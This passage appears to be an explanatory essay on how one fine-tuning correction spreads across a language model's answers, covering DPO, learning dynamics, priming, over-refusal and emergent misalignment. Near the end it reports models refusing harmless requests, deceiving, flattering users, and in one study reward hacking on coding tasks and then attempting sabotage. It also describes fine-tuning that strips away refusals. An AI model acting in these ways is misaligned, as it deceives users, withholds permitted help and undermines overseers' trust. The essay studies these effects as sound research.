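If the robot has only the log, it should lower the value of that ramp the most and of other wet ramps nearly as much. Dry ramps and wet floors should lose less, and the turn should lose only as much as the map implies. The robot should ask her about dry ramps before it stops using them permanently.

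## How one training example changes a language model's other answers

A supervisor who corrects a language model's answer to one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all. Suppose a shop's support model tells a customer that he can return opened headphones, and the supervisor changes the answer to "No". She probably wants the same answer for opened earbuds, but not for a faulty kettle. The model's training determines which questions it treats as similar, since it has no map like the robot's, or features for water and slope.

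### The reward inside the probabilities

In DPO, the supervisor marks "No" as better than "Yes". The method's formal link to reward comes from the problem of finding a policy that earns a high reward r without moving far from the reference model π_ref. A constant β sets the cost of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem for a prompt x and an answer y:

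π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and DPO assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to the other depends only on this difference. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of "No" and halved that of "Yes". The implicit rewards then differ by log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a person prefers "No".

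Because of this cancellation, the implicit reward can only compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to the headphones question would leave the policy unchanged, so preferences between answers to a prompt can't show whether it has ten good answers or ten bad ones. A value function for the robot, by contrast, could compare the ramp with the lobby.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the link to individual tokens. They show that a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, can serve as optimal Q-values for a problem that includes the cost of leaving the reference model. For a token a that turns the unfinished answer s into s′, this gives

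β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side has the same form as the TD error with γ = 1. For an optimal policy it is an advantage, so it already includes the later consequences of choosing that token.

The result holds for every language model, even one that nobody has corrected, because any set of logits is optimal for some reward. This makes it less informative than it sounds. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits don't determine a unique value for the unfinished answer.

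DPO also works without bootstrapping. Its loss covers the whole answer, so a preference affects the early tokens directly rather than through later value estimates. TD learning keeps the reward fixed and changes the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation, whereas DPO changes the model's probabilities, and the equation then defines the reward that would make them optimal.

PPO keeps its value estimates in a separate critic, so an engineer can examine how one correction changed the critic separately from how it changed the policy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, also learn a separate Q function and use it to guide the reference model. They argue that PPO and DPO can fail to fix shortcuts inherited from pre-training. *ShiQ*, which adapts Q-learning to language models, reports that treating the logits as values and training them with a naive Q-learning update is ineffective.

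The formal link therefore justifies treating a DPO-trained model as a ranking of answers to the same prompt, but not treating changes in its answers to other prompts as evidence about a shared value function. To predict those changes, an engineer has to examine the training update.

### One update and another prompt

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one update into three parts. For answers of a single token, training on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ by approximately

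Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

- G is the error signal. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the model's current probabilities at x minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.
- K is the gradient kernel between the two prompts, with an entry for every pair of tokens. It determines how much of the error signal carries over to x′.
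- A depends on the model's current probabilities at x′. It subtracts the average change, because the probabilities there must still add up to 1.

Suppose the support model can answer only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for the headphones question. The correct answer is "No", so the error signal is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). To keep the example simple, let the kernel be a single number that applies to each word separately. One update then has these effects:

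| Question | η × kernel | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones (corrected) | 0.5 | 70% → 56% | 20% → 34% |
| Opened earbuds | 0.25 | 60% → 52% | 30% → 38% |
| Faulty kettle | 0.25 | 98% → 97.4% | 1% → 1.4% |
| Opening hours on Sunday | 0 | No change | No change |

The earbuds and the kettle have the same kernel value with the headphones, but the kettle answer barely changes because the model is already almost certain of it. How much an answer changes therefore depends on the model's certainty as well as on similarity. Repeated corrections could still gradually change the kettle answer, since each one pushes it in the same direction.

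Real answers have many tokens, so the full formula adds up the effects of every token in the training answer. Because the kernel then depends on the answers as well as the prompts, the same formula also covers other answers to the corrected prompt.

Ren and Sutherland tested these predictions on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and tracked the probabilities of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the correct answer became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of it, which the model never trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. This happened because training initially raises the probability of similar text, but the effect weakens as the error signal shrinks, and the growing probability of the exact training answer leaves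 less for everything else. Random word sequences, which share little with the training answer, became less likely from the start.

By contrast, the probability of answers to other questions in the training set kept rising, even when the model was answering an unrelated question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B. For example, the support model would bring up the headphones policy in an answer about gift cards.

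The effect of one training example on other answers also depended on more than similarity in meaning. Training on one answer written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, however different their content. A supervisor who writes all her corrections in one distinctive style could therefore teach the model that style more reliably than the policy she wants it to learn.

The analysis assumes that the relative influence between examples stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this in their settings, but kernels can change considerably over long training, as they did in the reinforcement learning experiments on churn.

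### When "not that" strengthens the favourite answer

DPO has two error signals, one pushing the preferred answer's probability up and the other pushing the rejected answer's down. Both weaken as the model learns to separate the pair. The downward push can have an odd side effect that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and a trainer only penalizes one of them. With a step size of 1 and a plain softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, the penalty lowers the rejected answer's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability. The likeliest answer gets the largest increase. The table compares penalizing the least likely answer, D, with penalizing the likeliest, A:

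| Answer | Before | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.3% | 74.8% |
| B | 12% | 6.8% | 15.5% |
| C | 7% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Penalizing D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, yet A's probability rises by more than nine. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which nobody criticized. If the trainer wanted B, her correction made it less likely. Penalizing A instead makes all the alternatives more likely, as she would expect.

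For a logistic regression model, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected answer always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The remaining answers tend to lose probability, and they tend to lose more when the model strongly favours one answer and when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO with a fixed dataset, because people or other models wrote both answers in each pair and the model being trained might rarely produce either.

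Every answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked eventually became less likely during this kind of DPO, including the preferred one. The gap between preferred and rejected answers still grew, so the model was learning the ranking. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answer itself rose only from −130 to −90.

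These likeliest tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer, because the model predicted each one after the earlier words of the preferred answer. The measurement shows that the probabilities became more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland think this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

Their remedy, which seems backwards, was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the later penalty no longer fell on very unlikely text. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary version before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% before and 60% after. After six epochs, the win rates fell to 67% with ChatGPT and 54% with Claude.

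Real training combines upward and downward pushes over many tokens, so the simple proof doesn't fully cover it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found the same effect in models that process images and text. It attributes the problem to DPO often failing to shrink the downward push enough on "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already gives low probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO and identifies tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalize. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same three-part formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, but simplifies the analysis to the first token of each answer.

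A bare "no" from the supervisor is safest when it rejects an answer the model often gives. If she rejects a rare answer, she should also supply the right one, and an engineer should check whether the model has become even more likely to give its usual answer.

### A new fact in the wrong places

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest measurements of how far the effect of a single text spreads. Its dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts that range from plain facts to fantasy and randomly ordered words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. For example, one text says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

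Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each text. They inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, while the model was also learning ordinary material. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and calculated a priming score:

priming = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

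A similar ratio for the original text measured how well the model had memorized it. After learning that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Along with the fact, it had learned to say "vermilion" when asked about colours. The effect was much weaker, but still present, for prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

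Priming is a ratio, so a word can get a high score by going from extremely rare to rare. Sun and colleagues therefore also generated text from one model and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose.

Of eight measures taken before training, the probability the model gave to the keyword in its original sentence best predicted the amount of priming. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little priming above that. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and for both pre-training text and instruction data. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them.

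The error signal only partly explains this. If the keyword has a probability of 50%, its error is 0.5, but at probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, the error is almost exactly 1, so the first update is about equally strong in those two cases. A less likely word needs a larger total change before the model memorizes it, which could cause more priming. In PaLM 2, memorization and priming rose together during the first five updates, but in Llama and Gemma they didn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still unknown.

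Sun and colleagues developed two ways to reduce priming. The first, called stepping-stone rewriting, spreads the surprise over several words. For example, a text stating that a ripe banana is vermilion is changed to call it a bright red-orange first, and then vermilion. They applied this to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simple paraphrases, or texts spelling out the consequences of the fact, reduced priming less. Since rewriting changed the keyword's probability while keeping the content, this is better evidence than the correlation alone that the keyword's probability affects priming.

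The second method, ignore-k pruning, undoes the largest 8% of parameter changes after the model trains on a text. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while memorization stayed largely intact and general next-word prediction on Wikipedia text didn't get worse. Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern. Undoing only the largest 4% reduced priming much less. Keeping only the largest 15%, a more common way of pruning updates, preserved both memorization and priming. The largest changes therefore seem to cause much of the priming without being necessary for learning the text.

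These methods reduce spread, but the two scores don't show whether useful spread remains. They cover the original sentence and contexts where the keyword doesn't belong, but not new questions to which the fact applies, such as which colour would suit a joyful painting. For the shop, an engineer would want the headphones correction to stop affecting gift-card answers but still apply to the earbuds.

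When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the keyword's initial probability predicted priming much less well. If a correction matters for only one conversation, keeping it in the prompt may be the easiest way to limit its reach, because the model's parameters don't change.

### One example that restores refusals

Wide spread can also be useful. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL database queries raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse (its attack success rate) from 1.5% to 18.5%. Training on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised it to 95.5%.

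They then trained the damaged models on one more example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The repair consisted of ten passes over this single example:

| Model | Original attack success | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
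| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The result was almost the same when the harmful data also included the repair example's exact question with a harmful answer. The models also recovered after being corrupted with 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. The researchers then repaired GPT-4.1, whose attack success rate had risen to 12.4% after SQL training. The repair brought the rate back to 0, but it used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer.

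The repair barely affected the models' other skills. On SQL queries, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, the three models in the table lost at most 0.3 points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 45.78 to 45.76 after the repair, and GPT-4.1 went from 86.40 to 86.38. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, where an overly broad refusal would be most likely.

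Zhang and colleagues explain the wide effect through the gradients. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns ordered by size. The 20 largest patterns in a safety example's gradient contained 86% to 95% of its total squared size, depending on the model. A gradient this concentrated is called low-rank. Its largest patterns were nearly opposite to those of the harmful training.

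Part of this is expected, because a single short example can't produce many independent patterns. Comparing examples is more informative. For three general refusals, the main directions of the gradient overlapped with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore push the model in much the same direction, so one can substitute for many.

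Moving the parameters along only the twenty leading directions was enough to restore refusals, but the size of the move mattered. At less than about 0.8 times the standard strength, many attacks still succeeded. Above 1.2 times, the model started refusing harmless requests and its performance on the main task fell quickly. Adding more safety examples to the ordinary repair also reduced task performance, without making the model much safer.

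### New lesson or old habit?

A single example about security checks can't contain much information about fraud, weapons and privacy. The models had already learned to refuse such requests before the harmful training, so the example may have reactivated an old behaviour. The results mostly support this explanation. Attack success returned to about zero for Llama, and fell to somewhat below the much higher starting points for Mistral and Qwen. If the example had taught a general rule from nothing, the results probably wouldn't follow each model's earlier level so closely.

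Zhang and colleagues also chose the example in a way that favoured reactivation. They started with 256 harmful requests and refusals written by the original Llama-2 chat model. They then looked for the example that would bring the damaged model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original's, while preserving the damaged model's new skills. The result shows how much a well-chosen correction can do, but a supervisor who corrects the first bad answer she sees may achieve less.

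The content of the example mattered. One damaged Llama-2 model had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Training it on a refusal about illegal activity reduced the rate to 0.6%, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. Two general refusals reduced it to 0%. A correction that states the broad reason may therefore spread more widely than one tied to a special case, even when both reactivate the same behaviour.

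Zhang and colleagues tested only models with earlier safety training. Until someone gives the same example to a base model that has never learned to refuse, their result is weak evidence that one correction can teach a broad new behaviour. It is much better evidence that fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour without erasing it.

Refusals are also an unusually easy case, because nearly the same answer is right for every harmful request. The shop's policies differ by product, and the model may never have seen them. Correcting the answer about headphones can't restore a returns policy the model never learned.

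### Feedback that stays with one prompt

In fine-tuning, the model's kernel determines how far a correction spreads. *SPARK* (Pham, Doan and colleagues, 2026) sets part of that scope in advance. It uses feedback from another model to speed up GRPO training, which generates several long answers to every prompt. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Each check shows where the draft model's probabilities differed from the large model's.

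Pham and colleagues found that if the draft model had missed a token in one answer, it was 1.37 to 1.50 times as likely to miss that token in another answer to the same prompt. A miss in an earlier, independent round of generation made almost no difference, with ratios between 0.93 and 1.03. They therefore share feedback among the answers to one prompt and delete it when the round ends.

Within a prompt, similarity determines the size of each correction. The draft model's adjusted logits at a new position c are

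z̃(c) = z(c) + η Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)(uᵢ · u(c))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the large and draft models' probabilities at an earlier position i, restricted to the most likely tokens, and wᵢ is that position's weight. The vector u is a short description of the context. If the draft model gave a token too little probability earlier, that token's logit rises most in contexts whose descriptions resemble that of the earlier context. This has the same structure as an update through a gradient kernel, but the engineer decides which prompts can share feedback. The descriptions keep improving from one round to the next.

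Pham and colleagues compared different scopes using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Acceptance length measures how much of the draft the large model accepts per check, and the last column compares training speed with ordinary GRPO:

| Scope of the feedback | Acceptance length | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.65 | 1.83× |
| One answer | 3.24 | 1.96× |
| All answers to one prompt | 3.28 | 2.02× |
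| All prompts in the batch | 3.12 | 1.92× |
| Kept for later rounds | 3.05 | 1.85× |

Sharing corrections across unrelated prompts worked worse than correcting each answer separately, but better than making no correction. Sharing them among answers to the same prompt worked slightly better than separate corrections, though this result comes from one model and dataset. Across 21 combinations of models and datasets, SPARK raised the average training speedup from 1.75 to 2.31 with one type of draft model and from 1.94 to 2.11 with another.

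An engineer could choose the scope of human corrections in the same way, by measuring whether an objection to one answer predicts objections to others. The data would be much scarcer, since the large model provides detailed feedback at every check, while a supervisor may comment only once a day. Mistakes would also do more harm than in SPARK, where the large model still checks every token and a correction that spreads too far only wastes time. The supervisor's returns policy also has to apply to the next customer, so deleting her correction after each prompt would keep it from spreading far enough.

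## Language models that apply feedback too widely or too narrowly

A supervisor can also state the scope of a correction in words. Instead of correcting one answer from a shop's model, she might write, "No refunds on opened headphones." The model should then apply the rule to opened earbuds but leave its answers about faulty headphones unchanged. In experiments, models often applied such corrections well beyond their stated limits. Other corrections failed when the wording changed or when the model moved from chat to a task with tools.

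### Written feedback with a stated limit

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *RLVF*, using 100 written remarks that were each meant to apply only in some situations. The researchers wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. One remark was that the model should answer specific Python questions with a code snippet and no explanation. The prompt "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope for this remark. A question about C++ libraries for trees is near-scope, because it resembles the in-scope prompts but the remark doesn't cover it. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

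Their method, C3PO, turns one remark into training data for the model, in this case Mistral-7B-Instruct:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the remark could apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would.
3. For the in-scope prompts, the model revises its answers to follow the remark.

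Training then minimizes a loss with three terms:

loss = DPO loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × SFT loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × SFT loss (near-scope)

The DPO term teaches the change. For a revised answer y⁺ and an original answer y⁻, it is

−log σ(log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here π₀ is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once training has doubled the probability of the revised answer and halved that of the original.

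The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) terms protect existing behaviour. Each is −log π(y | x), where y is the model's answer to prompt x before training, so the loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the model's answers to unrelated prompts and lookalikes.

Stephan and colleagues also derive the optimal policy for the DPO term. When β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀, is 1, this policy answers in-scope prompts exactly as the model does when it revises its answer given the remark. If the model misunderstands the remark while revising, C3PO therefore can't correct the error and trains the model to repeat it.

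GPT-4 scored each method by comparing the new answers with the old ones on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the new answer follows the remark much better. Simple rules replaced GPT-4 for 14 of the remarks. In-scope adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. The overall score is the average of in-scope adherence and one minus unwanted change.

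| Method | In-scope adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Remark in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus prompts to leave alone | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

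A model that ignored every remark would score 0.5 overall, so most of these methods were only slightly better than doing nothing. The prompt in the first row told the model to apply the remark only where it was relevant, but the model still changed many other answers. Asking it to reason about relevance first made it more cautious everywhere, including where the remark applied.

DPO without the protective terms did worse than doing nothing. The trained model's answers reflected the feedback least on prompts where it applied, and changed most often on prompts where it didn't. Adding prompts whose answers should stay the same improved both scores, so narrowing a correction doesn't always weaken it. One possible reason is the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability towards answers nobody asked for. The SFT terms would counteract this by keeping ordinary answers likely.

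Protection can also be too strict. In another version, Stephan and colleagues made the model match its old probabilities for every possible next token on the protected prompts, and it followed the feedback substantially less where the feedback applied. They also trained separate sets of add-on weights for 20 remarks. Adding these sets together in pairs caused almost no loss of adherence and no extra unwanted change.

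These scores measure scope by GPT-4's standard, because GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts and judged most of the answers. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the training prompts. A person who wrote "No refunds on opened headphones" might intend the rule to cover different cases than GPT-4 assumed.

### Learning from what users write next

Most users never write a rule, but many object to an answer in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model directly on these follow-ups. After the user's message o, the software calculates how likely each token yᵢ of the earlier answer would have been if the model had already seen the message:

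advantage of yᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o) / π(yᵢ | x)]

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens before yᵢ. If the follow-up lowers a word's probability from 20% to 5%, its advantage is −1.39 and training makes the word less likely. When a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the words after "YES" become less likely.

Training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations raised its score from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on the instruction-following test IFEval. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on both, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries for beginners, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's answers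 soon did too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at follow-ups unrelated to the previous answer. If the user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the advantages are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing. This is a useful safeguard against treating unrelated messages as corrections, but it doesn't show how far a real correction spreads. For example, a request to make a work email more formal gives words such as "Hey" large negative advantages, and the main experiments don't test whether the model then becomes stiff in messages to friends.

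Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a reward model to imitate an expert's detailed written assessments of some outputs, then train a language model against the reward model. As training continues, the language model produces outputs unlike those the expert assessed. Eventually the reward model's scores keep rising while the expert's fall, a problem known as over-optimization. The expert then assesses new outputs and the cycle repeats.

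Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories from the feedback of a stronger model, which stood in for the human expert. It achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training on the expert's scores, and all of it with three times fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for research experiments, achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Reward models that learned only the expert's scores, without the written reasons, were much easier to over-optimize. The reasons seem to have helped the feedback carry over to outputs the expert had not yet seen. But each model was tested on prompts from the same task it was trained on, so these results don't show whether feedback spreads between tasks, for example whether praise for an unusual metaphor would also change how the model writes a safety notice.

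### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the best-known case of a correction that spreads too far. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and it starts refusing harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces the refusal of harmless requests to the gradient kernel. Its experiments fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The kernel between harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes started high and stayed about the same throughout training, so training a model to refuse one also trained it to refuse the other. Early in training, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

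The proposed remedy, DCR, adds a stage before the refusal training, which is itself unchanged. This stage uses 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes to train the model to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer, while the later layers stay frozen. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, the similarity of these internal representations limits the size of the kernel. When measured on a small sample, the kernel between the groups fell substantially.

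The table compares this with refusal training alone. OR-Bench and PHTest contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and were not used in DCR training. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model's answers beat those of the model with refusal training alone, so the latter scores 50%.

| Model | Training | Answers OR-Bench | Answers PHTest | Safe on harmful requests | Quality |
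|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals only | 72% | 75% | 72% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | With DCR | 83% | 86% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With DCR | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals only | 59% | 85% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | With DCR | 85% | 90% | 91% | 46.0% |

DCR made all three models more willing to answer harmless requests, with little or no loss of safety. But it also made the two larger models' answers somewhat worse, and Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%. Adding the same 250 lookalikes to the ordinary fine-tuning data worked less well than DCR, which separates the two kinds of request before teaching refusals. On OR-Bench, the added examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34% to 53%, left Llama-3-8B's at 59% and slightly lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's.

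### Features nobody meant to teach

The lookalikes at least share words with harmful requests, but a model can also tie a correction to formatting, tone or sentence structure. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because developers assemble training data from separate sets, each with its own purpose and accidental patterns.

Researchers traced several cases in Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all its training data. One set of about 11,000 prompts taught the model to push back against users' false assumptions. About 250 had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct reply was that he didn't. The finished model had learned to object to the form of the question whether or not the claim was true, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

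Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of data to check what had caused the false denials. Removing the false-invention questions reduced them, as did adding similar questions, with correct answers, about true inventions. In every mixture, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the pushback data also reduced false denials, so related training examples had reinforced one another.

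Other triggers had even less to do with the lesson:

- **Formal vocabulary.** The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding set. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested.
- **Questions about who made a model.** Only 220 of 940,000 training prompts taught Tülu 3 about its own identity, but it sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models too.
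- **Mathematical typesetting.** One mathematics set often combined LaTeX, a typesetting language, with answers that used a software tool. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made Tülu 3 use the tool's commands 50% more often. It had no access to the tool and made up the results, so its accuracy fell.

Commercial models have similar problems. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that repeatedly generates prompts and keeps those that cause the most serious failures. When the program searched for unwarranted refusals, all 75 of the final prompts caused them in Haiku 4.5, compared with 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the prompts were selected for causing failures, these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Rephrasing the prompts reduced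 the failures only slightly, so they didn't depend mainly on exact wording.

If the shop's supervisor corrects the model only in conversations with angry customers, the model may therefore learn to refuse refunds to angry customers. An engineer who reads the corrections one at a time could easily miss this, because each correction is right.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Training a model on one kind of bad example can also make it behave badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including violent suggestions for making quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on bad medical or financial advice can cause it too.

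If every training example contains harmful financial advice, the data fit the broad lesson "give harmful advice" as well as the narrow one, "give harmful financial advice". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution much more easily, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their tests, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more broadly it misbehaved. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so other training methods may still find a narrower solution.

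Researchers have several competing explanations for why the broad solution is easier. One is that the model already represents a harmful persona, which narrow training strengthens. Another is that the data imply a bad intention, which the model then applies elsewhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these explanations are hard to compare because researchers have supported them with different models and data.

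Their own benchmark, EMERGE, uses the same procedure for eight models and 13 harmful datasets. It tests eight kinds of misbehaviour and leaves out questions from the subject of the training data. The shift in each behaviour is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55% is thus a shift of 0.5. The table shows average shifts across the datasets for five of the models:

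| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The spread was very uneven, with no clear relationship to model size. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its deception score rose sharply. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%, so the absolute increases are smaller than these shifts might suggest. Part of Ministral's result may come from a loss of ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 points. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Each combination had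 only one training run.

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the harmful answers caused the spread. But the usual single score for emergent misalignment misses much of this spread. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, although their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

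Zhang and colleagues partly predicted this unevenness from a model's internal activations, which they recorded for each test question before the harmful training. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the model's answers were afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the type of task mattered more than the subject. Models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved as tutors in many subjects, and did so more than models trained on bad critiques.

 

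Models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved as tutors in many subjects, and did so more than models trained on bad critiques.

### Limiting the spread

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from its training examples. The engineer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out once the model is in use. Suppose the supervisor's corrections are accurate but curt. If every training prompt includes "Answer curtly", the instruction accounts for the tone, so training puts less pressure on the model to become curt in general.

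In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, getting rewards without doing the work. It then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not go on to misbehave in other ways.

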